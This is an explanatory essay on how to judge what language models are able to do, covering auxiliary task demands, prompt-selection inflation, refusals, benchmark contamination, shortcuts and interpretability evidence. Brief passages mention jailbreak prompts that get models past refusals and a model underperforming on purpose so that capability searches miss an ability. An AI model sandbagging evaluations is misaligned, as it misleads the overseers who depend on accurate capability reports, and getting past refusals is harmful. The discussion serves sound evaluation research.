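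In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical information in the activity of a network's layers and concluded that even sentence probabilities may not measure linguistic competence accurately. Their method also has a weakness because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, the information researchers decode from a network sometimes has little effect on what the network does.

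Whether a demand is auxiliary also depends on the ability someone wants to know about. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that judging sentences explicitly is separate from being sensitive to grammar. But a school that wants a model to mark essays needs it to identify which sentences are wrong. For the school, explicit judgement is part of the ability, so the lower score is the relevant one.

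### Sentences inside sentences

Comparing people and models can mislead if the test makes extra demands on only one of them. English speakers can put one clause inside another, as in "The keys that the guard holds are rusty". The outer subject, "keys", takes "are", and the inner subject, "guard", takes "holds". Adding "near the cabinets" separates "guard" from "holds", as in "The keys that the guard near the cabinets holds are rusty".

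Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested whether four Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keep track of both pairs. Their preprint, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), reports that the models did almost perfectly on the short sentences. With three more words between the inner subject and its verb, they fell below chance in one condition. A model that had lost track of the subject should have been right about half the time, so these models seem to have matched the verb to the wrong noun. People had done better on such sentences in an earlier experiment.

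Andrew Lampinen objected that the test had given people instructions, training and feedback but had given the models only the sentences. He therefore put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), two examples were enough for the smaller of his two models to match people, and to beat them on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every kind of sentence, and both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen points out that two examples contain less information than the instructions people had received.

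Two sentences seem far too few to teach a network English grammar, so the models had probably already learned the agreement rule, and the examples helped them apply it. The extra gain from eight examples is harder to interpret, because those examples may also have taught the models something. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes from this dispute that people, too, may do well on the most complex sentences only after some experience with the task.

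Lakretz and colleagues' result still holds for sentences presented without examples. A program that checks single sentences for errors would receive them that way, and the models they tested would have done that job badly. But the result doesn't support the conclusion that people have a grammatical ability that these networks lack. It also concerns old models. The preprint dates from 2021, and Lampinen first published his reply in 2022. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that by 2025 Oh and Linzen were arguing that current language models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks.

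### An alphabet out of order

A similar dispute about analogies is harder to settle, because the two sides disagree about what the ability includes. In a typical puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles like this, including new ones.

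Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models the puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. For example, if an invented alphabet contains the run M, T, K, R, D, then MTK should become MTD. The models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Their argument has force because the ordinary alphabet appears all over the text that models learn from, so a model might complete ABC-style puzzles from familiarity with letter sequences. Someone who has grasped the idea of "two places further on" should be able to apply it to any order.

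Webb and colleagues replied that same year that the new puzzles also require counting. To move two places from K, a model has to find K's position in the invented alphabet and count from there. They argue that language models count badly unless they can use a tool, such as one that runs Python code. A model could therefore recognise the relation between ABC and ABE and still give the wrong letter.

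Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. People also have to keep track of how many places to move, but they can look back at the printed alphabet as often as they like, so the same demand may be easy for them. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a demand is auxiliary for a system if the resulting failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. This is a sensible rule, but nobody can apply it with confidence without knowing how the model solves the ordinary puzzles. If it solves them by recognising familiar letter sequences, Lewis and Mitchell's test removed what the model normally relies on to succeed.

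An evaluator could test this more directly by numbering the letters of the invented alphabet, so that the model didn't have to count, and asking the question again. Success would make Webb and colleagues' explanation much more plausible, while another failure would suggest that counting was a poor explanation. Giving the model a Python interpreter is a less clean test, because someone would have to check that the program only counted and didn't also work out the analogy. The disputed results come from models from 2024 or earlier, and many newer systems routinely run code or reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to what those systems would do.

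In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Xia Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) removed obstacles in this way on a large scale. (Xia Hu works at Google DeepMind and is not the Jennifer Hu who ran the grammar studies.) They divided 10 image and video tasks into 46 steps and tested 12 recent models on them. In one task, for example, a model has to work out where the camera was before it can put pictures in order. For each step, the researchers could give the model the right answers to the earlier steps, give it wrong answers, or give it no help.

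When models were given the right answers to earlier steps, the average score on steps that required reasoning rose from 41% to 72%, so more than half of the apparent reasoning failures went away. On steps about space and time, 72% to 75% of the errors remained, so a real lack of ability is more likely there. But even wrong answers to the earlier steps improved the reasoning scores of 10 of the 12 models. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing how the problem breaks down into steps, which is more help than just removing an obstacle.

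### Too little computation

A language model makes one pass through its network for each token it generates. If it has to begin with the answer, it must do all the work in a single pass. If it writes out its working first, each new token allows another pass, and later passes can use the earlier results, which are now in the text. Millière and Rathkopf cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that Transformers cannot, in a single pass, solve many problems that require several dependent steps, but can do more as they generate more intermediate tokens.

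According to Hu and Levy, the linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model's mistakes are mistakes of competence. A person who misreads a complicated sentence may get it right with more time, but Katzir holds that more time and resources don't help a language model. Hu and Levy take his reason to be that the network's parameters and the preceding text completely determine its next-word probabilities. That is true of a single pass, but a model can use extra time to write out its working, and models often answer correctly after doing so when they would otherwise have failed.

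Developers train reasoning models to produce long working before they answer. These models show the effect clearly because an evaluator can change how much working they may do. Millière and Rathkopf report that Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that allowing more working improved results on difficult mathematics and science questions. The same model could fail a question when allowed little working but answer it correctly when allowed more.

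Written working might also help by giving the model useful phrases to read. Geiping and colleagues (2025) avoided this complication by building a model that can repeat part of its internal calculation without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf describe its response to a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". The sentence and the network stayed the same, and no text was added.

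Most people would say that Kevin can detect forgeries even if he can't do it in half a second. But allowing a model enough extra time or computation can change what it means to say that the model is able to do something. A model that can only divide could find the factors of 8,051 by trying one prime after another until it reached 83. It would be fair to say that this model can factor small numbers, but the same method would take longer than the age of the universe on 200-digit numbers. The evaluator should therefore report how much computation the model needed along with its success rate, especially if a user would not have access to that much.

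### A right procedure that loses out

The evidence for interference comes mainly from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Researchers like this task because it is simple enough that they can work out what the network is doing.

A network trained by Nanda and colleagues (2022) first memorised the sums in its training data and then formed a general procedure that would also work for new sums, but it still did poorly on new ones for a while. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the memorised answers were interfering with this procedure, and the network's results improved once further training had removed them. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained network can contain several procedures for the same task, which may interfere with one another.

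Suppose a network has learned a general procedure that adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, but a leftover from memorisation adds 5 points to a wrong one. The network outputs the wrong answer even though its general procedure found the right one. An evaluator who looked only at the output could not distinguish this network from one that has no general procedure.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, may have found something similar in full-sized language models. They tested 17 models on 192 versions of a well-known psychological test for children. In the original, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief will say he will look in the blue cupboard. In half of the researchers' versions, the character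 saw the object being moved and so had a true belief.

The wording at the end of the text to complete made a large difference. Models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones when the text said that a character "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said that the character "goes to get" the book. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often write "she thinks" when she is mistaken, so models learn to expect a mistake after the word. They isolated and altered the part of a model's internal activity associated with "think" and found that it was driving the answers.

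So a model may follow who knows what in a story and still get a question about a true belief wrong because of one word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues leave this possibility open, and they note that similar verbs influence people's answers too. But the same association also helps models with false beliefs, where it may produce right answers even if the model hasn't followed who knows what. The experiment therefore shows that the word interferes with something, but not that it interferes with an understanding of belief.

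Interference that never goes away is a difficult case for any account of ability. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a network has the competence if it contains a working general procedure. For Harding and Sharadin, a model with different parameters is a different model, so removing the memorised answers would create a new one. If no prompt or other setting lets the general procedure produce the answer, the original network never succeeds, and it seems odd to call it able to do the sums. It might be clearer to say that the network contains a correct procedure for adding but is not able to add.

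### Success under some conditions

These cases help to explain the appeal of the "orthodox analysis", Harding and Sharadin's name for the looser rule on which reliable success under some background conditions is enough. In the notation of the threshold account:

M is able to do the task if and only if there is some B for which (1/n) Σᵢ s(qᵢ, B) ≥ t

As before, s(qᵢ, B) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Kevin's bad results in a dim room no longer count against him, because he does well in another room. Lampinen's models count as able to handle nested sentences because they do so after two examples. But the same conditions have to work for the queries as a whole, so an evaluator can't choose the best wording for each question after seeing the answers. She does this when she gives a model credit for getting any one paraphrase right.

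Under this rule, a model has an ability if its success rate is high enough under at least one set of conditions. Failures can't rule out the ability, however many there are, because there are always other conditions to try. This is why evaluators spend so much effort on elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out an ability.

The rule can also count a model as able to do something it can't. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy, one of the background conditions, as any function that turns queries into inputs. That definition allows a function that turns (23, 34) into "Repeat the number 57" and (27, 38) into "Repeat the number 65". With this strategy, a model that can only copy would succeed on every sum, because the evaluator's prompting function does the addition.

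An evaluator who had to give the same instructions for every query could not use this trick, but could still put all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers into the prompt, with their answers, and then ask for 23 + 34. At about six tokens per sum, the table would take roughly 50,000 tokens, which many current models can accept. The model would only have to look up the answer. As with the network that had memorised its sums, questions from outside the table would test whether the model can add.

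A prompt that explains how to add column by column is harder to judge. It contains no answers, and the model has to carry out every step, like someone who bakes a good soufflé by following a recipe. We would readily say that this person can make a soufflé with a recipe, but less readily that they can make a soufflé. One way to judge how much a prompt contributes is to give it to a much simpler system. An ordinary search program could use the table of sums, so success with the table shows very little about a language model, but the same program could not use Lampinen's two example sentences.

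Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a condition about what the model is trying to do, which a later section discusses. Whichever solution one accepts, a claim that a model is able to do something is much more informative if it includes the prompt that produced the success.

### The best of twenty prompts

Trying many prompts and keeping the best one has the same flaw as testing many versions of a model and reporting the best score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on a test of 50 items, and the model's true success rate is 70% with every prompt. If she keeps the prompt with the highest score, its expected score is about 82%. Her threshold is 80%, so she concludes that the model is able to do the task, even though its true success rate is below the threshold with every prompt she tried.

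| Prompts tried | Expected score of the best prompt | Chance that at least one scores 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 8% |
| 5 | 77% | 34% |
| 20 | 82% | 81% |
| 100 | 85% | Almost 100% |

These figures are accurate only if the results for different prompts are independent. If the evaluator uses the same 50 items each time, and the model fails the same hard items whatever the prompt, the scores will be closer together and the best one will be less inflated.

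Comparisons between models can be unfair when one model is tested with more prompts than another. A company that tried 100 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's could report scores of 85% for its own and 70% for the competitor's, even if the two models were equally good.

Here too, the evaluator should test the winning prompt again on new items. If the prompt's true success rate is 70%, it has about an 8% chance of reaching 80% on 50 new items and only about a 0.1% chance on 200. If a prompt truly raises the success rate to 90%, it will do about as well in the second test as in the first. The evaluator should report the second score, and she will need another new set of items if she then looks for a better prompt.

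### Refusals, filters and a little extra training

A model can also fail because it declines to answer. Suppose it receives 100 chemistry questions, refuses 60, and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. Its success rate is 36% of all the questions, or 90% of those it answered. We can't infer from either figure how many it would have got right if it had answered all 100, because it may have refused the hardest questions. Evaluators should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

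As Harding and Sharadin note, "jailbreak" prompts can often get a model to answer requests that it would normally refuse. If the answers are correct, the model was able to do the task even when it refused, but if they are wrong, it may have been unable to do it all along. A refusal by itself is hardly evidence either way. Nor is the fact that an output filter blocked an answer, because the answer may have been correct.

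Sometimes a model leaves something out because it tends not to include it, even though it can. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) examined 300 stories and pieces of advice from three commercial models and found none in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When he asked the same models for examples of such solutions, they supplied them 80% to 87% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the models can write such stories, since he asked for examples rather than complete stories and did all the classifying himself. But it would be a mistake to infer from the 300 texts that the models could not describe a miracle.

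Fine-tuning can provide evidence of an ability that no prompt has brought out, at least if very little fine-tuning is enough, as Harding and Sharadin require. Suppose a network fails a test of addition, and a developer then trains it on 100 sums with their answers. If it then gets 95% of 8,000 other sums right, it seems unlikely to have learned to add from those 100 examples. More probably, it could already add and needed to learn what kind of answer the test required. The developer could check this by giving the same 100 examples to a network with no earlier training. If that network learned to add, the examples would have been enough to teach the skill.

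The findings of He and colleagues fit this interpretation. They report that instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) improves performance but has little effect on the competence they measure inside the network. But more training doesn't always remove obstacles. In experiments by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, instruction tuning reduced the influence of the word "thinks", while further training for reasoning increased it.

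A network might learn a task from 100 examples because it already had most of what the task requires, even if it couldn't yet do the task. A Spanish speaker may need only a few months to learn Portuguese because so much of what she knows carries over, but nobody would say that she could speak Portuguese before she began. The number of examples alone therefore doesn't show whether the network could already do the task. This distinction matters for a claim about what the network is able to do now, but hardly matters for deciding whether to release a network that others can fine-tune, since they could give it the ability in an afternoon either way.

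### When failure does count

A program for recognising cats clearly cannot translate Greek, but nobody could ever show that a model lacks an ability if every failure could be excused. The orthodox analysis allows for such a lack in principle, since there may be no conditions in which the program succeeds. It is still unclear how much an evaluator has to search for such conditions before she can reasonably believe that there are none.

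Her failure to find an ability is better evidence the more likely she was to find it if it existed. Let p be the probability she gave to the model's having the ability before she searched, and d the chance that her search would reveal it if it were there. If we ignore successes by luck or trickery, then after an unsuccessful search:

P(able, given no success) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50%. If she tried only a few obvious prompts and d is 30%, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 41%. After a thorough search, it falls to 17% if d is 80% and to about 5% if d is 95%. Running the same poor prompt a thousand more times barely increases d, so it adds very little evidence.

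It is difficult to know d, the probability that a search will bring out an ability the model has. Researchers could estimate it by training several models to hide an ability they have, then measuring how often a team unaware of this training brings it out. The estimate would be too high if natural obstacles are harder to remove than artificial ones. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case a search designed for accidental obstacles could easily miss the ability.

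An evaluator can also test the excuses for a model's failure one at a time. Each excuse should be an obstacle that someone can remove or measure. "It can't count" qualifies, because she can do the counting for the model and repeat the test. She can't check "It might succeed with some prompt nobody has thought of", and that excuse applies equally to the cat program. If a model keeps failing after she has provided examples, let it write out its working and supplied the answers to earlier steps, the simplest explanation is that it can't do the remaining step.

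How sure an evaluator needs to be that a model can't do a task depends on the consequences of being wrong. If she wrongly concludes that a model can't summarise contracts, a law firm may miss a useful tool for a few months. The same mistake about helping someone make a pathogen may lead the developer to release the model without safeguards. A 5% chance of being wrong is probably acceptable for contracts and much too high for pathogens. In that case, she may have to say that nobody has yet got the model to do it, list what she tried, and leave the developer to plan as though someone eventually will.

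## When does a model succeed at something it is not able to do?

A language model that receives the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" will probably reply 57, which is the right answer to the sum, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin regard such a success as a coincidence, because the model is repeating a number and happens to meet the success condition for addition. In their second example, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to reply 57.

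An evaluator can easily see what went wrong in these cases because the instruction is in the prompt, but a coincidence that comes from the choice of test items is much harder to notice. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin is sorting vases by their condition instead of detecting Ming forgeries. If every forgery in his test happens to be battered and every real Ming vase is well preserved, he will classify every vase correctly.

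Raising the threshold would not expose Kevin. He passes at 80% and at 100%, and he would still pass if the evaluator added a thousand vases from the same collection. A high threshold protects against lucky guesses, but Kevin is following a rule that gives the right verdict as long as the forgeries are battered.

### Rules that happen to fit the test

Kevin's rule is a shortcut, a method that gives right answers on the test inputs but doesn't work for the task in general. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge who knew the lawyer resigned" implies that the judge resigned, but not that the lawyer resigned, even though it contains the words "the lawyer resigned".

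In 2019, McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, a language model that did well on the standard tests of this task. Harding and Sharadin report that three simple rules could largely explain its high scores. One was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on new examples that McCoy and colleagues built to make the rules give the wrong answer. They concluded that it was often "right for the wrong reason".

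Suppose a program accepts the second sentence of a pair if all its words appear in the first, and rejects it otherwise. The table shows how it would do on an invented test of 1,000 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Pairs in the test | Program gets right |
|---|---|---|
| All words shared, and the second sentence follows | 380 | 380 |
| All words shared, but the second sentence doesn't follow | 20 | 0 |
| Some words not shared, and the second sentence doesn't follow | 540 | 540 |
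| Some words not shared, but the second sentence follows | 60 | 0 |

The program scores 92% by comparing words. A model that uses the meaning of the sentences, but gets one in ten pairs of every kind wrong, scores 90%. If the threshold is 91%, the program passes and the better model fails. On the 80 pairs where comparing words gives the wrong answer, the model would get about 72 right and the program none. But these pairs make up only 8% of the test, so they have little effect on the total score. A test of only these pairs would separate the two at almost any threshold.

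A model that takes a shortcut may still have the ability being tested. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the example of asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah, but we don't conclude that they can't tell Moses from Noah. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer, apparently by matching the question to a familiar pattern. To find out whether such a model knows the story, an evaluator would have to ask something that the pattern doesn't answer, such as who built the Ark.

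### Answers the model has already seen

A model can also succeed because the test questions or their answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such a model to a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor might suspect that she has been reusing questions and that the student has memorised the answers.

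An early example involves the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public collection of paired quantities in which the task is to say which one causes the other. In 2023, while studying how well language models reason about causes, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised this collection. According to Harding and Sharadin, a typical test for memorisation is to give a model part of an item and see whether it can supply the rest. If it can, its right answers on that item are weak evidence of causal reasoning. But a model may also have learned something from an item it can't recite.

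Contamination has since affected SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming. OpenAI published it in August 2024, with 500 problems that people had checked. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each problem comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code to fix the issue, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. Because the projects are open-source, their own later fixes are also likely to be on the internet, where developers collect training data.

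OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether it or the models caused the remaining failures. The audit found that models had been trained on some of the problems and that some of the automatic tests rejected working solutions.

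For the second fault, OpenAI examined 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty tests. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so this percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. But those 82 problems are already 16% of the benchmark.

Faulty tests lower scores and exposure to the official solutions raises them, but the two effects don't cancel out. Suppose the faulty tests accept a solution only if it includes some detail that the problem doesn't mention. A model that solved all 500 problems but left out those details would pass 418 of them, or about 84%. A model that had seen the official solutions could score higher by reproducing the details, so an evaluator who set the threshold at 90% would be selecting models that had seen the answers. The real tests may be less strict, so a score above 84% would not prove contamination.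 But a rise from 81% to 91% should not be treated as a clear improvement in programming.

### Which items separate the explanations?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds because it has a general method or because its training data was contaminated. If it has a general method, it gets 90% of items right, published or not. If it has memorised published items, it gets 95% of those right but only 20% of unpublished ones. She tests it on 20 published items, and it gets 18 right.

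To compare the explanations, she works out how probable this result would be under each of them and divides one probability by the other. The result is called a likelihood ratio. For r right answers and w wrong ones on published items:

likelihood ratio = (0.90 / 0.95)ʳ × (0.10 / 0.05)ʷ

With 18 right and 2 wrong, the ratio is about 1.5, so the result favours the general method by 1.5 to 1. This is very weak evidence. She then writes 5 fresh items, and the model gets 4 right:

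likelihood ratio = (0.90 / 0.20)⁴ × (0.10 / 0.80) ≈ 51

Five fresh items have told her much more than twenty published ones, even though the model's success rate fell from 90% to 80%.

| Result | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 published items | General method, by 3.2 to 1 |
| 18 of 20 published items | General method, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 19 of 20 published items | Memoriser, by 1.4 to 1 |
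| 20 of 20 published items | Memoriser, by 2.9 to 1 |
| 4 of 5 fresh items | General method, by 51 to 1 |

On these assumptions, a perfect score on the published items is evidence against the general method, because the memoriser is more likely to achieve it. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would therefore make the test worse at identifying a general method. Using many more published items would eventually help, but very slowly. If the model has a general method, one fresh item provides, on average, about as much evidence for it as 55 published ones.

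Her conclusion also depends on what she thought before the test. Suppose she knows that the published items have been on the internet for years, and she starts out thinking that memorisation is nine times as likely as a general method. She should then give the general method a probability of only about 14% after the published test, but about 85% if she uses the fresh items instead.

Fresh items are useful here because the two explanations predict very different results on them. They would not help her distinguish a general method from a shortcut that also works on fresh items. The program that compares words would score 92% on new pairs of sentences if they had the same mix of kinds as the old ones. A model getting 4 of 5 such pairs right would favour following the meaning over comparing words by only about 1.1 to 1. But one right answer on a pair where comparing words gives the wrong answer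 would show that the model was doing something else, at least for that pair.

A lower score on fresh items can have other causes. The new items may be harder, which an evaluator can check by giving both sets to people or to a model trained before either set existed. The new items may also introduce an auxiliary factor. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of asking a model to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it may fail because it has no direct access to the letters.

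### Exams written for people

Tests designed for people may not separate these explanations, because they rely on human skills tending to go together. Someone who can define irony can usually recognise it, so a teacher may learn a lot from asking for a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that language models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. For example, a model might explain that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme, and then write a verse in which they don't. A correct explanation, which would be good evidence that a student could write the verse, is therefore much weaker evidence that a model could.

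Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), raise a similar concern about the American bar exam. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but a law student's high score is informative partly because it usually comes with other things, such as practical experience and the ability to handle unfamiliar cases. An examiner doesn't have to test students for these separately if nearly everyone who passes has them, but an evaluator has to test a model for them because she can't assume that its skills go together in the same way.

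A model that can correctly define irony has an ability that would be useful to someone compiling a dictionary. But it is a mistake to treat a correct definition as proof that the model can recognise irony, which the evaluator could have tested by showing it some ironic sentences.

### Does the method matter?

So far, the wrong reason for a success has been one that would lead to failure on other items. It is less clear whether there is anything wrong with an odd method that never fails. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object will have fallen after a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances. EQUATION calculates the distance d from the time t and the acceleration due to gravity, g:

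d = ½gt²

On a particular test, LOOK-UP, which uses a table of measurements, gets 83% right. EQUATION gets 76% because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements. With a threshold of 80%, only LOOK-UP passes. But LOOK-UP can't answer a question about 2.35 seconds if its table has no entry for that time, while EQUATION gives about 27 metres, which is nearly right for a heavy object.

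Someone who thinks that understanding falling objects just means doing well on the test will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who treats the score only as evidence of understanding may prefer EQUATION because of how it works internally. Chen and colleagues don't take sides, but they point out that one could also prefer EQUATION without looking inside, since it does better on times missing from the table.

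The more possible questions there are, the less plausible it is that a model relies on a table of answers. A network could easily store all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a table with a trillion entries would cover only about one in 81 million of them. If a model correctly answers even one ten-digit sum chosen at random, a table of whole sums is a very poor explanation.

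Memory can also be part of a general method. Schoolchildren memorise the sums of single digits and learn a procedure for carrying. With only 100 memorised sums, they can add numbers of any length, given enough paper and time. The giant table is deficient because it cannot combine its entries to answer a new question.

Millière and Rathkopf, who introduced the giant table, object to what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's solution must lack generality if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. A pocket calculator adds in binary, which hardly anyone does in their head, but that is no reason to doubt its answers.

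They consider the objection that human thought is the only reasonable yardstick, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people have written. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but think these should guide the search for abilities in models, not serve as a list of conditions that every model must meet. If the definition of an ability included being in a biological brain, no experiment could show that a computer had it.

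This seems right as long as the claim is only that the model can do the task. The method still matters because it determines where the model stops giving right answers, as with the table of two-digit sums.

### Matching people without working as they do

The method matters more when someone claims that a model does a task the way people do. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments to predict what people choose. Its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reply in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that very different mechanisms can produce the same output, so good predictions can't by themselves establish human-like competence. They call this mistaken inference the "ascription fallacy".

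One example is a game in which a player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to one planet 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The player then chooses an alien on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly during the game. Researchers score a system by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to each choice a person made, so a lower score is better.

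Da Pelo and colleagues tested five general-purpose language models that had no extra training on psychology experiments but could retrieve documents about the rewards in the game. The last column of the table converts the average score into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean).

| System | Average score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
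| Best of the five models with documents | 0.54 | 58% |
| Worst of the five models with documents | 0.58 | 56% |
| A standard psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, from which Centaur was made | 0.63 | 53% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |

The models with documents scored close to Centaur, but Da Pelo and colleagues warn that the scores aren't strictly comparable. They had to estimate these models' probabilities by sampling each model's answer 150 times, whereas Centaur's came directly from the network.

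A more serious problem is that the documents showed which choices would pay off in the current round, which the human players found out only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the score for tossing a coin. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur can from the same information. But it shows that a system can come close to Centaur's score by using information that no human player had when choosing, which supports the argument about output.

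Da Pelo and colleagues also check whether Centaur has features that psychologists attribute to people playing this game. One is a memory limited to three or four items. Centaur doesn't have this limit, because it can refer back to the whole session. It is reasonable to require the limit in a theory of human decisions, but requiring it of a model that only has to win treasure would be mechanistic chauvinism, since a better memory is no handicap in that task. Millière and Rathkopf can therefore accept that output alone doesn't establish human-like competence and still deny that competence has to be human-like.

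### Evidence from inside the network

One way to find out which method a model uses is to examine its internal computations. An engineer who finds a working procedure for carrying digits there has reason to expect the model to get untested sums right.

Researchers often begin by training a probe, a small program that reads some piece of information from a network's internal activity. Chen and colleagues describe a network trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activity, even though the network had never been shown a board. This is some evidence that the network had learned more than which moves tend to follow one another.

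However, a probe may find information that the network does not use. Chen and colleagues point out that, similarly, we would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if she kept misapplying it, even if her brain turned out to encode the law.

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing the activity that seems to represent it and checking whether the output changes. Suppose they edit the part of the Othello network's activity that seems to represent one square, so that it encodes white instead of black. If the network then favours moves that would be legal on the altered board, it probably uses that information to choose its moves. If its moves stay the same, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use.

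Even experiments of this kind can mislead, because a change can affect the output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Millière and Rathkopf cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who identified this "interpretability illusion". Researchers may also find a genuine procedure for some inputs and wrongly assume that the network uses it for all of them. For example, a network could carry digits correctly in short sums but use only a rough estimate in long ones.

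Similarity to a brain is even weaker evidence. Centaur's developers reported that its internal activity could help predict brain scans of people playing the rocket game, with a correlation of up to about 0.37. When Da Pelo and colleagues asked three general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, the average correlations with real scans were between 0.86 and 0.93. The methods were too different for the two sets of figures to be compared. The instructions to the general-purpose models also included an example of a typical pattern, and the models may have done little more than copy it. That possibility is a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from a high correlation alone.

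A model's behaviour can also be evidence against a claim about what it has learned internally. Chen and colleagues report on a system that was trained on taxi routes and predicted routes well. When researchers used its predictions to reconstruct its map of the city, the map contained impossible streets. The system's success on the test was therefore poor evidence that it had an accurate map.

Evidence from inside a network is most useful when it leads to a testable prediction. If researchers think that a network adds by carrying digits, then disabling the part that carries should cause errors in sums that need carrying and leave other sums largely unaffected. If they are right about this and about new sums of different lengths, luck and memorisation become much less plausible explanations of the network's success.

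### A shortcut that works on every input

A model that has memorised its answers can have a specific ability in a deployment where it is never given a new question. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin works for an auctioneer and only sees vases he has seen before. He is always right because he has memorised which ones are forgeries. They accept that he can detect forgeries in that job, although he lacks the more general ability. They also think it would be fair to say that Kevin could detect Ming forgeries in general if he had memorised every Ming vase, or if his rule gave the right answer on every vase.

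A model that relies on a shortcut can sensibly be called able to do a task within the limits where the shortcut works, since general methods have limits too. The formula for falling objects, for example, gives badly wrong answers for a feather in air. But a physicist knows that the formula ignores air resistance and can say when to trust it, while the users of a shortcut often don't know what its success depends on.

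That matters because conditions can change without anyone noticing. Suppose the auctioneer starts receiving unfamiliar vases, and Kevin goes back to judging them by their condition. In the first year, he examines 1,000 vases, including 100 forgeries. All the forgeries are battered and all the originals are well preserved, so he gets every vase right. The forgers then learn to make vases that look well preserved, and in the second year 30 of the 100 forgeries are in good condition. Kevin still judges 97% of the vases correctly, which would satisfy most thresholds, but he now misses 30% of the forgeries.

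An evaluator who knows Kevin's rule can say that he is able to detect forgeries for this auctioneer as long as forgeries are in worse condition than originals. The auctioneer can then watch for well-preserved forgeries by having a laboratory test a few of the vases Kevin approves. If the evaluator doesn't know the rule, she can report only that Kevin was right about the vases he examined, and the auctioneer would be wise to have some of his verdicts checked every year.

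## Does it help to count only the cases in which the model tries?

Both failures and successes can mislead an evaluator, as when a chatbot refuses a chemistry question or Kevin sorts vases by their condition. In both cases she has counted a result from something other than the task she meant to test. Harding and Sharadin propose to deal with both problems by counting only the cases in which a model is, in a thin sense, trying to do the task. They call this the conditional analysis of model abilities (CAMA).

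### "She would if she tried"

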